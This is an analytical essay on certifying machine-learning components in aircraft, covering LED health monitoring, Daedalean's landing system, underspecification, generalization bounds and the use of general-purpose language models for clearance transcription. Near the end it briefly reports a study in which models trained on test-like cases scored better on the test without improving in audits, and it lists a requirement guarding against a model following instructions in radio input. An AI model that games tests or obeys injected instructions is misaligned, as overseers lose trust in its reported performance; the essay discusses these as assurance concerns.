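ADIMA's main requirement also shows that a requirement can include numbers and still be unclear. The system must predict each LED's health with about 5% false positives and less than 1% false negatives. In tests, the autoencoder marked 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged LEDs as new. Luettig and colleagues accepted both results, partly because the aged LEDs still worked. Accepting them is reasonable if "health" means whether an LED lights up, but both results miss their targets if it means whether the LED has aged.

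The frameworks exposed different aspects of the problem:

| Question | EASA's concept paper | Overarching Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Is the ODD complete? | The team had not met the objective for defining the ODD (DA-03) | No accepted way to show that nobody has missed a parameter |
| Are the data sufficient? | No reliable method for the later check of the ODD and data (DM-08) | No measure of whether the test data are sufficient |
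| Does the framework suit the system? | Objectives on human factors, explainability and ethics did not apply | The argument can fit the system, but the authority must approve the method first |

EASA's list helped identify unfinished work. The team did not cover 13 objectives or parts of objectives, including those for limiting errors in service (LM-04) and confirming that testing is complete (LM-16). Some would not apply to the DAL D version, and others concerned plans and procedures outside the project's scope. The team did not count DA-03 as met, although it had listed possible ODD parameters and studied their effects.

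The Overarching Properties argument helped explain why meeting all the listed objectives might not be enough. The team recorded its doubts as defeaters, and several concerned Intent. Nobody could show that the ODD was complete or that the data represented it, and developers had no guidance for listing the devices that might lie outside it. An applicant could define an ODD, have experts review it and formally satisfy DA-03 without resolving these doubts. The two frameworks therefore work well together, because applicants can use the objectives to decide what work to do and the defeaters to record any doubts that remain afterward.

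### A landing system in flight

Daedalean's landing system, EASA's example in its concept paper, is the closest published counterpart to GE's that has flown. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe its development and its flight tests with the FAA. They also give many of the numerical limits missing from EASA's annex:

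| Condition | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles |
| Height above the ground | 100 to 2,300 feet |
| Angle of descent to the runway | 2.5 to 8 degrees |
| Sideways deviation | Up to 5 degrees |
| Sun | More than 5 degrees above the horizon |
| Visibility | At least 4 kilometers |
| Image brightness, on the system's scale | 30 to 140 |
| Image contrast, on the system's scale | 25 to 95 |

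A tester can use these limits to decide whether the system should handle a particular approach. GE has no equivalent list. But like GE, Daedalean sets no limit on the error in its published sample of requirements, which states that the network "shall output runway geometry".

The team had people label more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports. At about 20 seconds per image, that comes to over 1,100 hours of work. It added 30,000 synthetic images but never collected a separate test set, because the system was still being designed. Instead, it held back some landings and some entire runways from training. The results after 275 rounds of training, for one of the six values that describe the runway's shape in the image, show how much the choice of test images matters:

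| Images | Median error | 95% of errors are below |
|---|---|---|
| Real images similar to the training images | 1.6 pixels | 18.3 pixels |
| Held-back landings on runways used in training | 1.1 to 5.8 pixels | 12.9 to 51.6 pixels |
| Runways not used in training | 17.3 pixels | 312.5 pixels |

The median error was about ten times as large on new runways as on familiar images. The network also underestimated its uncertainty on the new runways. About 68% of errors should have been within one standard deviation, as estimated by the network, but for this value only 27% were. These figures come from partway through development and would probably improve with more data. They still suggest that errors on other runways could be much larger than those on GE's test images, which all came from the training runway.

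The flight tests took place in Florida in March 2021, with a camera under the wing of a Cessna 182 and FAA staff on board. Over two flights and 18 approaches, the system generally gave useful guidance, including on some runways it had not seen in training. On the first approach, its output stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS path most of the time. The display drew the runway's outline over the camera image, so the pilot could check the result directly, which nobody can do in GE's unsupervised version. If the outline fits and the runway's width in the database is right, the calculated position is also right, however the network arrived at it.

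The failures came from several parts of the system. On two approaches to a new airport, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system never locked onto the intended one. It registered high uncertainty and gave no guidance. On another approach, it slightly underestimated the distance and altitude because the runway width in the database was wrong. Sharp maneuvers briefly broke its lock because the onboard computer was too slow.

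Between airports, the system briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway, apparently because the bridges resembled a runway's two ends. The written operating limits prohibit mistaking a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for a runway, but they don't mention rivers. Any pilot would agree that the prohibition should include rivers, yet a tester working from the list would have had no reason to look for them.

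The check for unfamiliar images was off during these flights because it wasn't finished. Daedalean's design combines limits on measurable qualities, such as brightness and contrast, with a limit on the network's uncertainty. This partly answers GE's question about off-nominal inputs. An image of a river in good light could pass the brightness and contrast limits, so the uncertainty limit would have to catch it. The engineers must choose how many good images to reject in order to catch more bad ones. Daedalean can tolerate rejecting more good images than GE can, since a pilot on approach can continue without the guidance or go around.

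As the light faded on the second flight, the system locked on at shorter distances, and on the final landing it did not engage. The FAA pilots said they could still see the runway when the system could not detect it. The team considers that landing well outside the written operating limits, so the system did not violate its requirements. If pilots need the guidance at dusk, those limits are too narrow. Daedalean would then have to widen them and improve the system, or pilots would have to rely on other equipment.

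## Whether data can record intended behavior

Some learned components have more of their intended behavior defined outside the training data than others. Collins Aerospace's cruise altitude network has a conventional algorithm that defines what it should output, while a camera-based landing system has little besides images and the corners that people marked on them.

| System | What gives the right answer, apart from the training data | Where it gives one |
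|---|---|---|
| Collins's cruise altitude function | A conventional algorithm | Any input engineers choose |
| ACAS Xu | Lookup tables | Every listed situation |
| GE's battery monitor | Draining the battery and measuring its charge | Any battery engineers can test |
| GE's runway network | The airplane's position in the simulator | Any scene the simulator can draw |
| Daedalean's landing system | People's judgment, with GPS as a rough check | Any image people can collect and label |
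| Boeing's avoidance network | A penalty, a reward, and six maneuvers written down after training | The cases engineers described |

One useful way to test whether training data records intended behavior is to ask what engineers would lose if they deleted it. For ACAS Xu they would lose nothing, because they could generate the same examples again from the tables. Daedalean would lose more than 200,000 human decisions about where a runway's corners are, and new annotators might decide some of them differently. GE's runway network falls between these two cases, because engineers can get correct labels for as many new simulated images as they like but have no assurance that those images look like real runways.

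At an FAA meeting in March 2024, NASA's Natasha Neogi asked, "Can an actionable specification for a function be extracted from a dataset?" She left the question open in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024). For flight systems, she recommended starting with functions that have clear requirements, a way to check the output, and a way to intervene when it is wrong.

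### Three candidates

The Overarching Properties allow the defined intended behavior to take any recorded form. For a learned component, it could be the labeled data, the trained network, or the written requirements together with the ODD.

People can review written requirements, and software can do some of the reviewing. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written to inform the FAA, explains that tools can check whether formal requirements are consistent and realizable. Requirements are realizable if, for any input the component may receive, some output satisfies all of them. Suppose one requirement calls for a position estimate from every image and another forbids any estimate when the image is too dark. A tool would find that no output satisfies both when the image is too dark, but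 it could not determine which requirement the stakeholders would rather keep.

Written requirements are weak in that they do little to specify the correct output for an individual input. For example, "Report the lateral position to within 1 meter" identifies the correct output only if the airplane's position is already known. A simulator or a survey provides that position in a test, but in flight the network has to provide it. Engineers can therefore use the requirement to detect a wrong answer only where they have an independent measurement.

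Labeled data give concrete examples of behavior that the requirements describe only vaguely. Agogino and colleagues write that data "can be seen as instances of the requirements", and they adapt the usual tests for requirements to data. Engineers validate requirements by showing that they are correct and complete, and validate data by showing that they are accurate, complete, relevant and representative.

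But an instance is not a rule. GE's runway network receives 128 brightness values. If each could take only 256 levels, the number of possible inputs would be

$$256^{128} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{308}$$

and the training set contains 179,327 of them. Nearly all the rest are noise that no camera would produce, but nobody can list the ones that a camera might. A data set used as the whole definition would leave the intended output for those images undefined. It would also turn every labeling mistake into part of the intention.

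Agogino and colleagues describe a way to link formal requirements to data. A tool breaks a requirement into its separate conditions and checks that the data contain an example in which each condition makes a difference. If a thrust reverser must stay shut when the airspeed is high or the wheels are turning slowly, the data need one example in which only the high airspeed keeps it shut and another in which only the slow wheels do. Engineers can generate any missing examples. The method cannot reveal a condition that the requirement omits.

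If the trained network itself defines the intended behavior, as the FAA's wording suggests, Correctness is trivial and the whole argument depends on Intent. Another objection is that engineers who train the same network twice on the same data get two different functions. Each would match its own definition perfectly, even on inputs where the two gave opposite answers.

### Many networks fit the same data

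*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives a small example of training data that fits two different rules. Networks learned to accept or reject strings of parentheses from 200,000 examples. One rule accepts a string if its parentheses are properly nested. The other accepts it if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The rules give different results for strings like ")(", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong. The training data had no such strings. On new strings of this type, the networks' scores ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which rule they had learned.

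D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many functions with almost the same low average error on new examples from the same source as the training data. This is a problem when those functions behave differently on inputs from other sources, because ordinary testing gives no reason to prefer one over another.

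They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the daily rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference between the two terms. Take two pairs of values:

$$0.6 - \tfrac{1}{2.5} = 0.2 \qquad\qquad 0.3 - \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.2$$

Both pairs fit the early counts equally well. With the first, each patient infects 1.5 others at the start and infections peak at about 6% of the population. With the second, each infects 3 others and the peak is about 30%. More early counts would not show which pair is right. Someone has to use information from outside the data set to find out how long patients stay infectious.

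The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
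| Heavily pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Photographs with motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |

A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on the corrupted ones. The networks also agreed with each other less often than their scores suggest. Two of them typically gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs, and for 51% of a set showing familiar objects in unusual settings. If each trained network defined its own intended behavior, all 50 would possess Correctness even though they gave different answers for the same photographs.

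A medical case is closer to GE's runway system. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random start of the last stage of training. On photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, the probabilities given by two of the networks they compared matched how often the disease was present almost equally well. On photographs from a fifth type, the two networks differed markedly in how well their probabilities matched. GE's design calls for cameras on the nose and left wing, but its data come only from the right wing.

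A smaller model would not necessarily avoid the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 simple linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic data. The models did about equally well on British patients, but their rankings on those patients were only weakly correlated with their rankings on other patients (0.135, where 1 would be perfect).

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they adapted a model six times from identical starting parameters, with different seeds. On recordings like those in the training data, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the familiar recordings did worst. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech, instead of 460 hours,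 reduced the seed's influence on the gaps between groups of speakers but did not remove it. The seed could therefore affect which accents a speech recognizer for air traffic controllers' instructions handles badly.

An applicant could partly justify disregarding the other networks because certification concerns only the frozen one. Engineers can test that network directly, and they could train several and install the one that does best under difficult conditions. But a good result on one test set may not carry over to the next. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks' proven resistance to small input changes on two test sets. For handwritten digits, the correlation between the two results was at least 96.6%. For a collection called Mars Frost, it fell as low as 31.1%.

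An applicant who retrains a model will want to show that the new version is at least as good as the approved one, which raises a related difficulty. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) finds that variation between random seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model outperforms another.

Knowledge from outside the training examples can determine behavior that the examples leave open. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) trained 278 small language models on statements about geometric relations between cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models' final training errors were within 5% of one another. Each model then learned a new task using cities from the same part of the world. When tested on combinations of cities from different parts,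 the models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. In a separate experiment, giving the models each city's true coordinates raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. Engineers who know a runway's geometry could try supplying it to a network in a similar way, but they would first have to know which structure the network needs.

### What labels and parameters omit

Training and testing compare the network with the labels, and the labels only stand in for what the stakeholders want. Suppose that a mistaken annotation rule shifts every answer by the same amount $b$:

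$$y_i = f^*(x_i) + b$$

A network that reproduced these labels perfectly would have a measured error of zero but an actual error of $b$ on every image. Collecting more examples under the same rule would only make the network reproduce the wrong quantity more precisely.

Accurately labeled data can also contain misleading clues. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The examples recorded the doctors' markings as well as the appearance of cancer, so a developer who wanted the network to learn only the appearance had to know about the ink.

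The ODD has a similar limit, since it lists only the parameters that someone thought of. To find others, Agogino and colleagues suggest exploring the ODD much as analysts look for hazards, by constructing scenarios of how crews will use the system and varying the conditions and events in each. They also use the category "novelty" for inputs that engineers have placed on the wrong side of the ODD's boundary. The second type of green LED in the ADIMA tests seems to belong there. The category helps engineers record such an input, but only after it has appeared.

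### What a generalization bound guarantees

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) describes a generalization bound as a probabilistic upper limit on the gap between a network's true error, which is its error on new inputs, and the error measured on the examples engineers have.

To state a simple version, count an output as an error if it falls outside a set tolerance. Let $\hat R(f)$ be the fraction of errors on $n$ examples drawn independently from a distribution $P$, and let $R(f)$ be the probability of an error on a new input from $P$. If training can return only functions from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the set satisfies

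$$R(f) \;\le\; \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A larger set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that training could return weakens the bound, because it is more likely that one of them fits the examples by luck.

GE's runway network has about 2,300 parameters. If the computer stores each in 32 bits, there are $2^{73{,}600}$ possible networks. With 179,327 training images and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.38. Even if the network made no errors in training, the bound would allow an error rate of up to 38% on new images. For a network with two million parameters and the same data, the square root is about 11, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

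Researchers have derived tighter bounds, but progress toward usable ones has been slow. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) proposed using such bounds in the hazard analysis of the whole system, but noted that practically useful bounds for deep networks were only about to emerge. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) still found a significant gap between academic results of this kind and certification requirements.

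Held-out test data give a much smaller gap. Because the network is fixed before testing, $\mathcal{F}$ contains a single function and $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ is zero. With 26,396 independent test images, the gap is less than 1 percentage point.

Even a tight bound limits only an average. If engineers divide the operating conditions into cases $C_1, \dots, C_K$, the error rate is

$$R(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(C_k)\, R_k(f)$$

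where $R_k(f)$ is the error rate within case $k$. Suppose one approach in a thousand meets standing water, and the network is always wrong there and always right elsewhere. Its overall error rate is 0.1%, which sounds excellent. Yet because the network is frozen, every aircraft that carries it will get wrong guidance on every such approach. Safety analysts need to know about that case, and the average conceals it.

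The bound also applies only to inputs drawn from $P$. Nobody knows the true distribution of inputs in service, so engineers use the test data as a substitute. Agogino and colleagues point out that conditions in use are rarely identical to those during development. They add that the usual measures of a network's performance are hard to relate to safety objectives.

### Counting tests without a failure

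Perfect test results lead to a simple calculation. If a component fails with probability $p$ on each independent test, the chance of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Values of $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5% are implausible, which leaves

$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \lesssim \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. GE gives average squared errors in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, so suppose instead that it had set a tolerance and that all 26,396 test images had met it. The failure rate would then be at most $3/26{,}396$, or roughly 1 in 9,000 images.

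The objective for a catastrophic failure is about 1 in a billion per flight hour. The two numbers have different units and are not straightforward to convert, because one bad image need not push the airplane off the runway and the system works for only a small part of each flight. As a rough comparison, if the images represented continuous operation at one per second, they would amount to 7.3 hours. That much time without a failure supports an upper limit of only about 0.4 failures per hour. Supporting the objective would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one airplane flying nonstop.

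Even the figure of 1 in 9,000 is too favorable, because successive images are not independent. Two pictures taken a second apart show nearly the same pavement in the same light. If each pass along the runway lasted 30 seconds and counted as one test, there would be about 880 tests, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 290.

No one could show by testing that conventional software meets the billion-hour objective either. Neogi contrasts learned components with physical parts, which behave continuously, so a few tests support wide conclusions. She adapted the contrast from a 2007 National Research Council report about ordinary software. Confidence in software at DAL A comes largely from traced requirements. Without them, testing has to provide more of the evidence than it can. At DAL D the problem is manageable, since 3,000 hours without a failure would be enough.

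### Ways to complete the record

Data can be part of the defined intended behavior if something else explains what the data are examples of. A workable record would combine the written requirements, the operational design domain (ODD), the annotation rules and the labeled examples, and would specify which takes precedence when they conflict. For example, if a label contradicts a requirement that the stakeholders have approved, the label is a defect. Several methods can add to such a record and strengthen the case for Intent.

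In the University of York's *The importance of intent*, Rob Ashmore, a fellow of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, accepts that developers encode desired functionality in training data. He considers this an advantage when people can collect examples of what they want but can't describe it precisely. He still recommends doing some of the traditional analysis.

Ashmore's example is again the thrust reverser, which should be available only on the ground. A designer who relies on the weight switches on both main landing-gear legs has to allow for a damaged switch, and might also accept one switch plus a turning wheel on the same leg. But on a wet runway the wheel may slide without turning. Each step adds a case that the one-sentence requirement didn't cover.

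For a learned component, Ashmore would have developers ask how the training data represent each case and how verification addresses it. He admits that both questions can be difficult to answer with confidence, and that collecting data on some system failures may be difficult or unethical. The method improves Intent because the cases come from people thinking about the purpose of the function. Although the list of cases can be incomplete, as an ODD can, developers need it before they judge the data, which suggests that data alone don't record intent.

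Partial specifications are requirements that constrain the output without fully determining it. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "contract" for an explicit statement of how a model should behave, and test contracts in three ways. They compare results across subgroups, measure performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one input and check that the output responds as it should. For a camera on the airplane's nose, an engineer could require that flipping the image from left to right reverse the sign of the lateral position:

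$$d(\text{mirror}(x)) = -\,d(x)$$

A partial specification can cover every image, including unlabeled ones. But a network that always answered zero could satisfy it, so partial specifications need to be used with labels.

Boeing's limit of 1.5 meters from the centerline is a partial specification for the whole taxiing system. Such a limit describes the outcome the stakeholders want without referring to pixels. The tool used in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* gives each test a continuous score instead of a pass or fail, which shows how close the test came to violating a requirement.

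Software can also extract rules from a trained network, in the form "if these units are active, the output is a runway". Agogino and colleagues include this among their verification methods. The rules describe what the network does, so they become evidence of Intent only when an expert reads them and agrees that the network ought to behave that way. Using them as evidence without this review would repeat the mistake of treating the network as its own specification.

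When nobody can define the right answer in terms of pixels, engineers could also base requirements on human performance. They could degrade clear runway images step by step, with haze or darkness, and measure the point at which pilots begin to misjudge the airplane's position. The network would have to remain accurate at least up to that point. This would address a common weakness, since D'Amour and colleagues note that many vision models fail under changes that people don't find challenging. It would also have provided a definite way to record the FAA pilots' remark about Daedalean's last landing, that they could still see the runway.

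Such a requirement comes from outside the training data, so it adds to Intent. But it is limited by human performance, since pilots misjudge runways too, and a test with a few dozen volunteers can't establish what happens in one approach out of a million. The comparison with pilots is also harder to make for a network like GE's, which receives 128 numbers instead of the picture a pilot sees.

Test examples are usually required to be independent of the training examples but drawn from the same distribution. They are therefore a fair check on whether the network learned what the data contain, which belongs to Correctness, but they have the same gaps as the training data. Test data would help with Intent if a separate team worked from the stakeholders' needs, chose its own conditions, and wrote its own annotation rules. Wherever the two teams' labels disagreed, they would have found a question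 that the requirements left open.

Underspecification can help engineers find gaps in the training examples. They could train ten networks with different seeds and look for inputs on which the networks disagree. The examples do not determine the correct output for those inputs, so someone can ask the stakeholders what it should be. Agreement is weaker evidence that the output is correct, since all ten networks would reproduce the same error in the labels.

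### Ways to limit the harm

Monitors and redundancy protect the aircraft when the record of intended behavior is incomplete, but they don't supply what is missing. If the training data included no wet runways, an input monitor that rejects unfamiliar images would stop the network from giving unreliable guidance on one. The stakeholders may still need guidance on wet runways, and the requirements may still omit them.

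How much redundancy helps depends on the source of the error. Networks trained with different seeds may make different mistakes on an input whose correct output the training examples don't settle, so comparing their outputs can reveal a problem. The networks will share any error that comes from the annotation rules, and probably those caused by a condition missing from the data. The radio and satellite checks in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* can catch both kinds of shared error.

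These protections can still make Intent easier to argue for the system as a whole, if the stakeholders agree to require less of the system. Engineers can require it to blank its display whenever its position estimate differs from the navigation system's by more than a set amount, and they can check that rule with conventional methods, even though nobody can write down the right output for every runway image. When a pilot can land without the display, the stakeholders might accept a system that often goes blank. That option is not available for GE's unsupervised version, which has no pilot to take over.

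## What this means for general-purpose models

Engineers designed each system described so far for one function. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, isn't trained for any single function, and people use it for many. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have issued final guidance on certifying an aircraft system that contains such a model.

### What the agencies have said

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA said it would cover large language models later and grouped them with hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with other techniques such as explicit rules. The 2025 rule proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and also leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The joint industry standard will at first cover only supervised learning. That scope suits language models poorly because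 most of their training uses unlabeled text.

The proposed Issue 03 seems to go further. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarizing the draft's opening chapters, reports that language models are now in scope, though EASA did not mention them when it announced the draft in June 2026. According to the post, EASA would allow off-the-shelf models if their criticality is strictly limited and their performance is carefully evaluated. The draft covers only AI built for specific jobs, and EASA considers artificial general intelligence impossible to certify at present. If the summary is accurate, an applicant could propose a language model for one job in an aircraft but not for general use.

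The FAA's public statements are mostly about AI as a tool. In its roadmap, the FAA proposes using AI to improve safety work "from monitoring to system development and testing". A language model could help by drafting test cases or comparing two sets of requirements. The FAA's administrator said in November that the agency was looking at AI for certification projects, according to Daleo (2026) in *Bedford*. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) names advances in AI as one reason automation will grow.

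A conversational assistant in the cockpit fits poorly with the roadmap's rule against treating AI as a human. The FAA wants pilots to understand that a system containing AI is not another human "with whom they can reason or negotiate". People do reason and negotiate with chatbots, so a designer would have to make clear to the crew what the system can do and how it fails.

In September 2026, EASA offered a test for whether a tool needs qualification, the process of showing that it is fit for its task. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. Outside aviation, a draft ISO standard on AI and functional safety has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

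EASA's test works well when checking an output is easier than producing it, as with a mathematical proof that a program can check. It works less well for Intent. Suppose a language model drafts the operational design domain (ODD) for a runway detector and omits standing water. A reviewer can confirm that every listed parameter is sensible, but finding the missing one requires thinking through the whole operation again. An applicant who claims that such a list has been fully verified should have to show that someone has thought through the operation in this way.

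### Intent without a function

To argue for Intent, an applicant needs stakeholders who can state what they want, a record of it, and a list of the conditions of use. All three are hard to provide for a general-purpose model considered on its own.

Users of a general-purpose model can say what they want from it, but their purposes conflict. If a controller departs from standard wording on the radio, a pilot wants a transcript of exactly what the controller said, while an instructor preparing a lesson may want the standard phrase. Each output is right for its purpose, so nobody can choose between them before choosing the model's function. Safety analysts also cannot assign the model a design assurance level (DAL), because a wrong digit that is harmless in a short story could be dangerous in an instruction to descend.

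The record is a bigger problem. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Training reduces

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the word that someone wrote at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave it. (In practice, the units are often fragments of words.) The written word takes the place of the label. But Daedalean's annotators were all answering one question, where the runway's corners are, under rules made for that purpose. The people who wrote the web pages, novels and manuals used in pretraining had no such question in front of them, and some of them were joking or mistaken.

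Developers don't collect pretraining data to define any one function, so a reviewer has no intended function to check the data against. Even a perfect record of what people write would not specify what a particular aircraft system should output. Developers later train the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its outputs. These examples and ratings reflect intentions, but mostly the developer's, and they cover many tasks, perhaps none involving aviation radio.

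The operating conditions are also hard to list. Daedalean's landing system has eight listed parameters, while a language model accepts any text up to a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are $10^{5000}$ possible inputs of 1,000 words, though most are gibberish. The lack of a natural scale matters more than the number of inputs. An engineer can divide the distance to a runway into intervals but has no similar way to divide up everything a person might ask. Foreseeable conditions also include abnormal ones, such as people trying to make a public chatbot misbehave.

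The model's unused abilities also make Innocuity difficult to establish. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a system that might need only the trigonometric functions from a software library but has the whole library installed. Engineers can list the other functions and examine each one. But a model's ability to write poetry uses the same parameters as its ability to transcribe speech, and no one has a complete list of what else it can do.

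### A bounded function: air traffic clearances

All these difficulties shrink once an applicant chooses a function. Suppose a company wants to display air traffic clearances as text so that pilots can compare them with what they heard. A clearance is a controller's authorization, such as "descend to flight level one two zero" (about 12,000 feet), which pilots hear over a noisy radio and repeat back. A general-purpose model that accepts audio would turn the speech into a few fields, such as "descend" and "120", and conventional software would display them. The pilots would still make every decision, so this would be a Level 1 system in EASA's scheme.

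The stakeholders are now pilots, controllers, the airline and the safety analysts, and they can say what they want. An ODD might look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

| Parameter | Permitted range | How the system enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English, with standard phrases and a list of local variants | Blank display if the wording doesn't fit |
| Noise | Speech at least 10 decibels above the background | Measured by conventional software |
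| Speaking rate | 80 to 220 words per minute | Measured from the audio |
| Controllers' accents | Those common in a listed set of regions | Limited by the aircraft's position |
| Overlapping speech | None | Blank display if detected |
| Length of transmission | Up to 20 seconds | Measured by conventional software |

The requirements would have to cover more than accuracy:

| Requirement | Reason |
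|---|---|
| Display a wrong value for at most 1 clearance in 10,000 | A wrong value could confirm a pilot's mishearing |
| Leave the display blank for at most 1 clearance in 50 | Pilots can manage without it, but not constantly |
| Never display a clearance meant for another aircraft | Call signs are often similar |
| When a controller corrects a clearance, display only the correction | The old value is no longer valid |
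| Meet the same error limit for values that controllers rarely assign | The model may favor familiar values |
| Treat everything on the radio as speech to transcribe | A language model may follow instructions in its input |

A limit on the share of wrong words, such as MLEAP's target of about 10% for speech recognition, would not be enough. If the content of a clearance depends on five words, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all five are right only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time.

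The requirement about rare values is needed because training teaches the model to favor likely words. Suppose static obscures a flight level, and the sound fits "one one zero" twice as well as "one two zero". If the model has learned that 120 is five times as likely at this point in a descent, the combined odds favor 120 by 5 to 2, or about 71%. This tendency helps with unfamiliar accents, since the likely words are usually right. But a controller may assign an unusual level to keep two aircraft apart, and an average over ordinary clearances would hide errors in those cases. Engineers therefore need a separate test set in which unusual values are common.

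The labels are easier to define than a runway's corners. Several people can listen to each recording and write down the level they hear. In many control centers, the controller also enters the assigned level into a computer, which gives an independent record. The annotation rules must still cover cases where the controller misspeaks. For this display, the right label is what the controller said, because the crew needs to notice the discrepancy and ask.

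Showing an error rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent clearances without a wrong value. If two people each spend 30 seconds on every clearance, the labeling takes 500 person-hours, less than half of what Daedalean spent on its images. The true effort would be larger because clearances from one controller on one afternoon resemble each other and so are not fully independent.

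Recordings of air traffic radio are available online, so a general-purpose model may have been trained on a public test set. The supplier may not disclose whether it was. An applicant who buys such a model can avoid this problem by testing it on clearances recorded after the supplier froze it. The applicant also has to control the prompt, the written instructions that accompany every recording. An engineer can trace each sentence of the prompt to a requirement, which restores some of the traceability lost in training, but only tests can show whether the model follows the prompt.

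General measures of competence add little, because a model could do badly on a test of aviation knowledge and still transcribe clearances very well, or the reverse. The best language model scored 82.7% on *Pre-Flight*, a multiple-choice test of operational knowledge, up from roughly 75% in early 2025 (Brooker and Hughes, 2026). A small, informal quiz of aviation professionals suggested that experts score about 95%. Brooker and Hughes propose the test for uses that are not safety-critical.

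This route gives an applicant the best chance of showing Intent under today's guidance, though a smaller speech recognizer trained for the task might do equally well and be easier to defend. Engineers have less need for a general-purpose model when they define the function more precisely. According to mefby, EASA's proposed Issue 03 would also let some systems qualify for a DAL one grade lower if they make operations safer overall. An applicant could seek the lower DAL by showing that the display catches more misheard clearances than it causes.

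### A published behavior document as the record

OpenAI has published a Model Spec that describes the intended behavior of its models, and Anthropic has published a constitution that explains how its Claude models should act and why. Since the Overarching Properties allow the defined intended behavior to be recorded in any form, an applicant could propose a document like these as that record.

It would be a better candidate than pretraining data because stakeholders can read it and object to it, and a reviewer can check it for contradictions. It also covers situations that no function-specific requirement mentions, such as what to do when two people give conflicting instructions. For the clearance display, a general rule that the model should admit uncertainty would support the requirement to leave the display blank.

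Anthropic's document is not a complete record of intended behavior because it contains almost nothing about the aircraft. For example, no general document specifies whether to display a clearance that the controller has just corrected. Anthropic also relies more on the model's judgment than on fixed rules, so the text alone often does not determine the right output. Two careful reviewers could apply it to the same case and disagree, with no way to establish whether the model had failed. The FAA's view that designers must decide in advance what a system does leaves little room for such ambiguity. Its rule against treating AI as a human is also hard to reconcile with a document written largely in terms of character and values.

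A document might record the intended behavior well and still have little effect on the model. Developers can try to address this in an unusual way, by training the model on the document itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) used older Claude models to test how far such training carries over to different situations. Training on documents about the constitution reduced misbehavior, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting.

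Training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on that test, but separate audits found no improvement. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in image classifiers. Explaining the reasons for good behavior, by contrast, seems to have narrowed the range of rules the model could learn.

These experiments concerned ethical dilemmas and general misbehavior, not aircraft functions. An applicant who relies on a behavior document would still need separate evidence that the model follows it in a cockpit.

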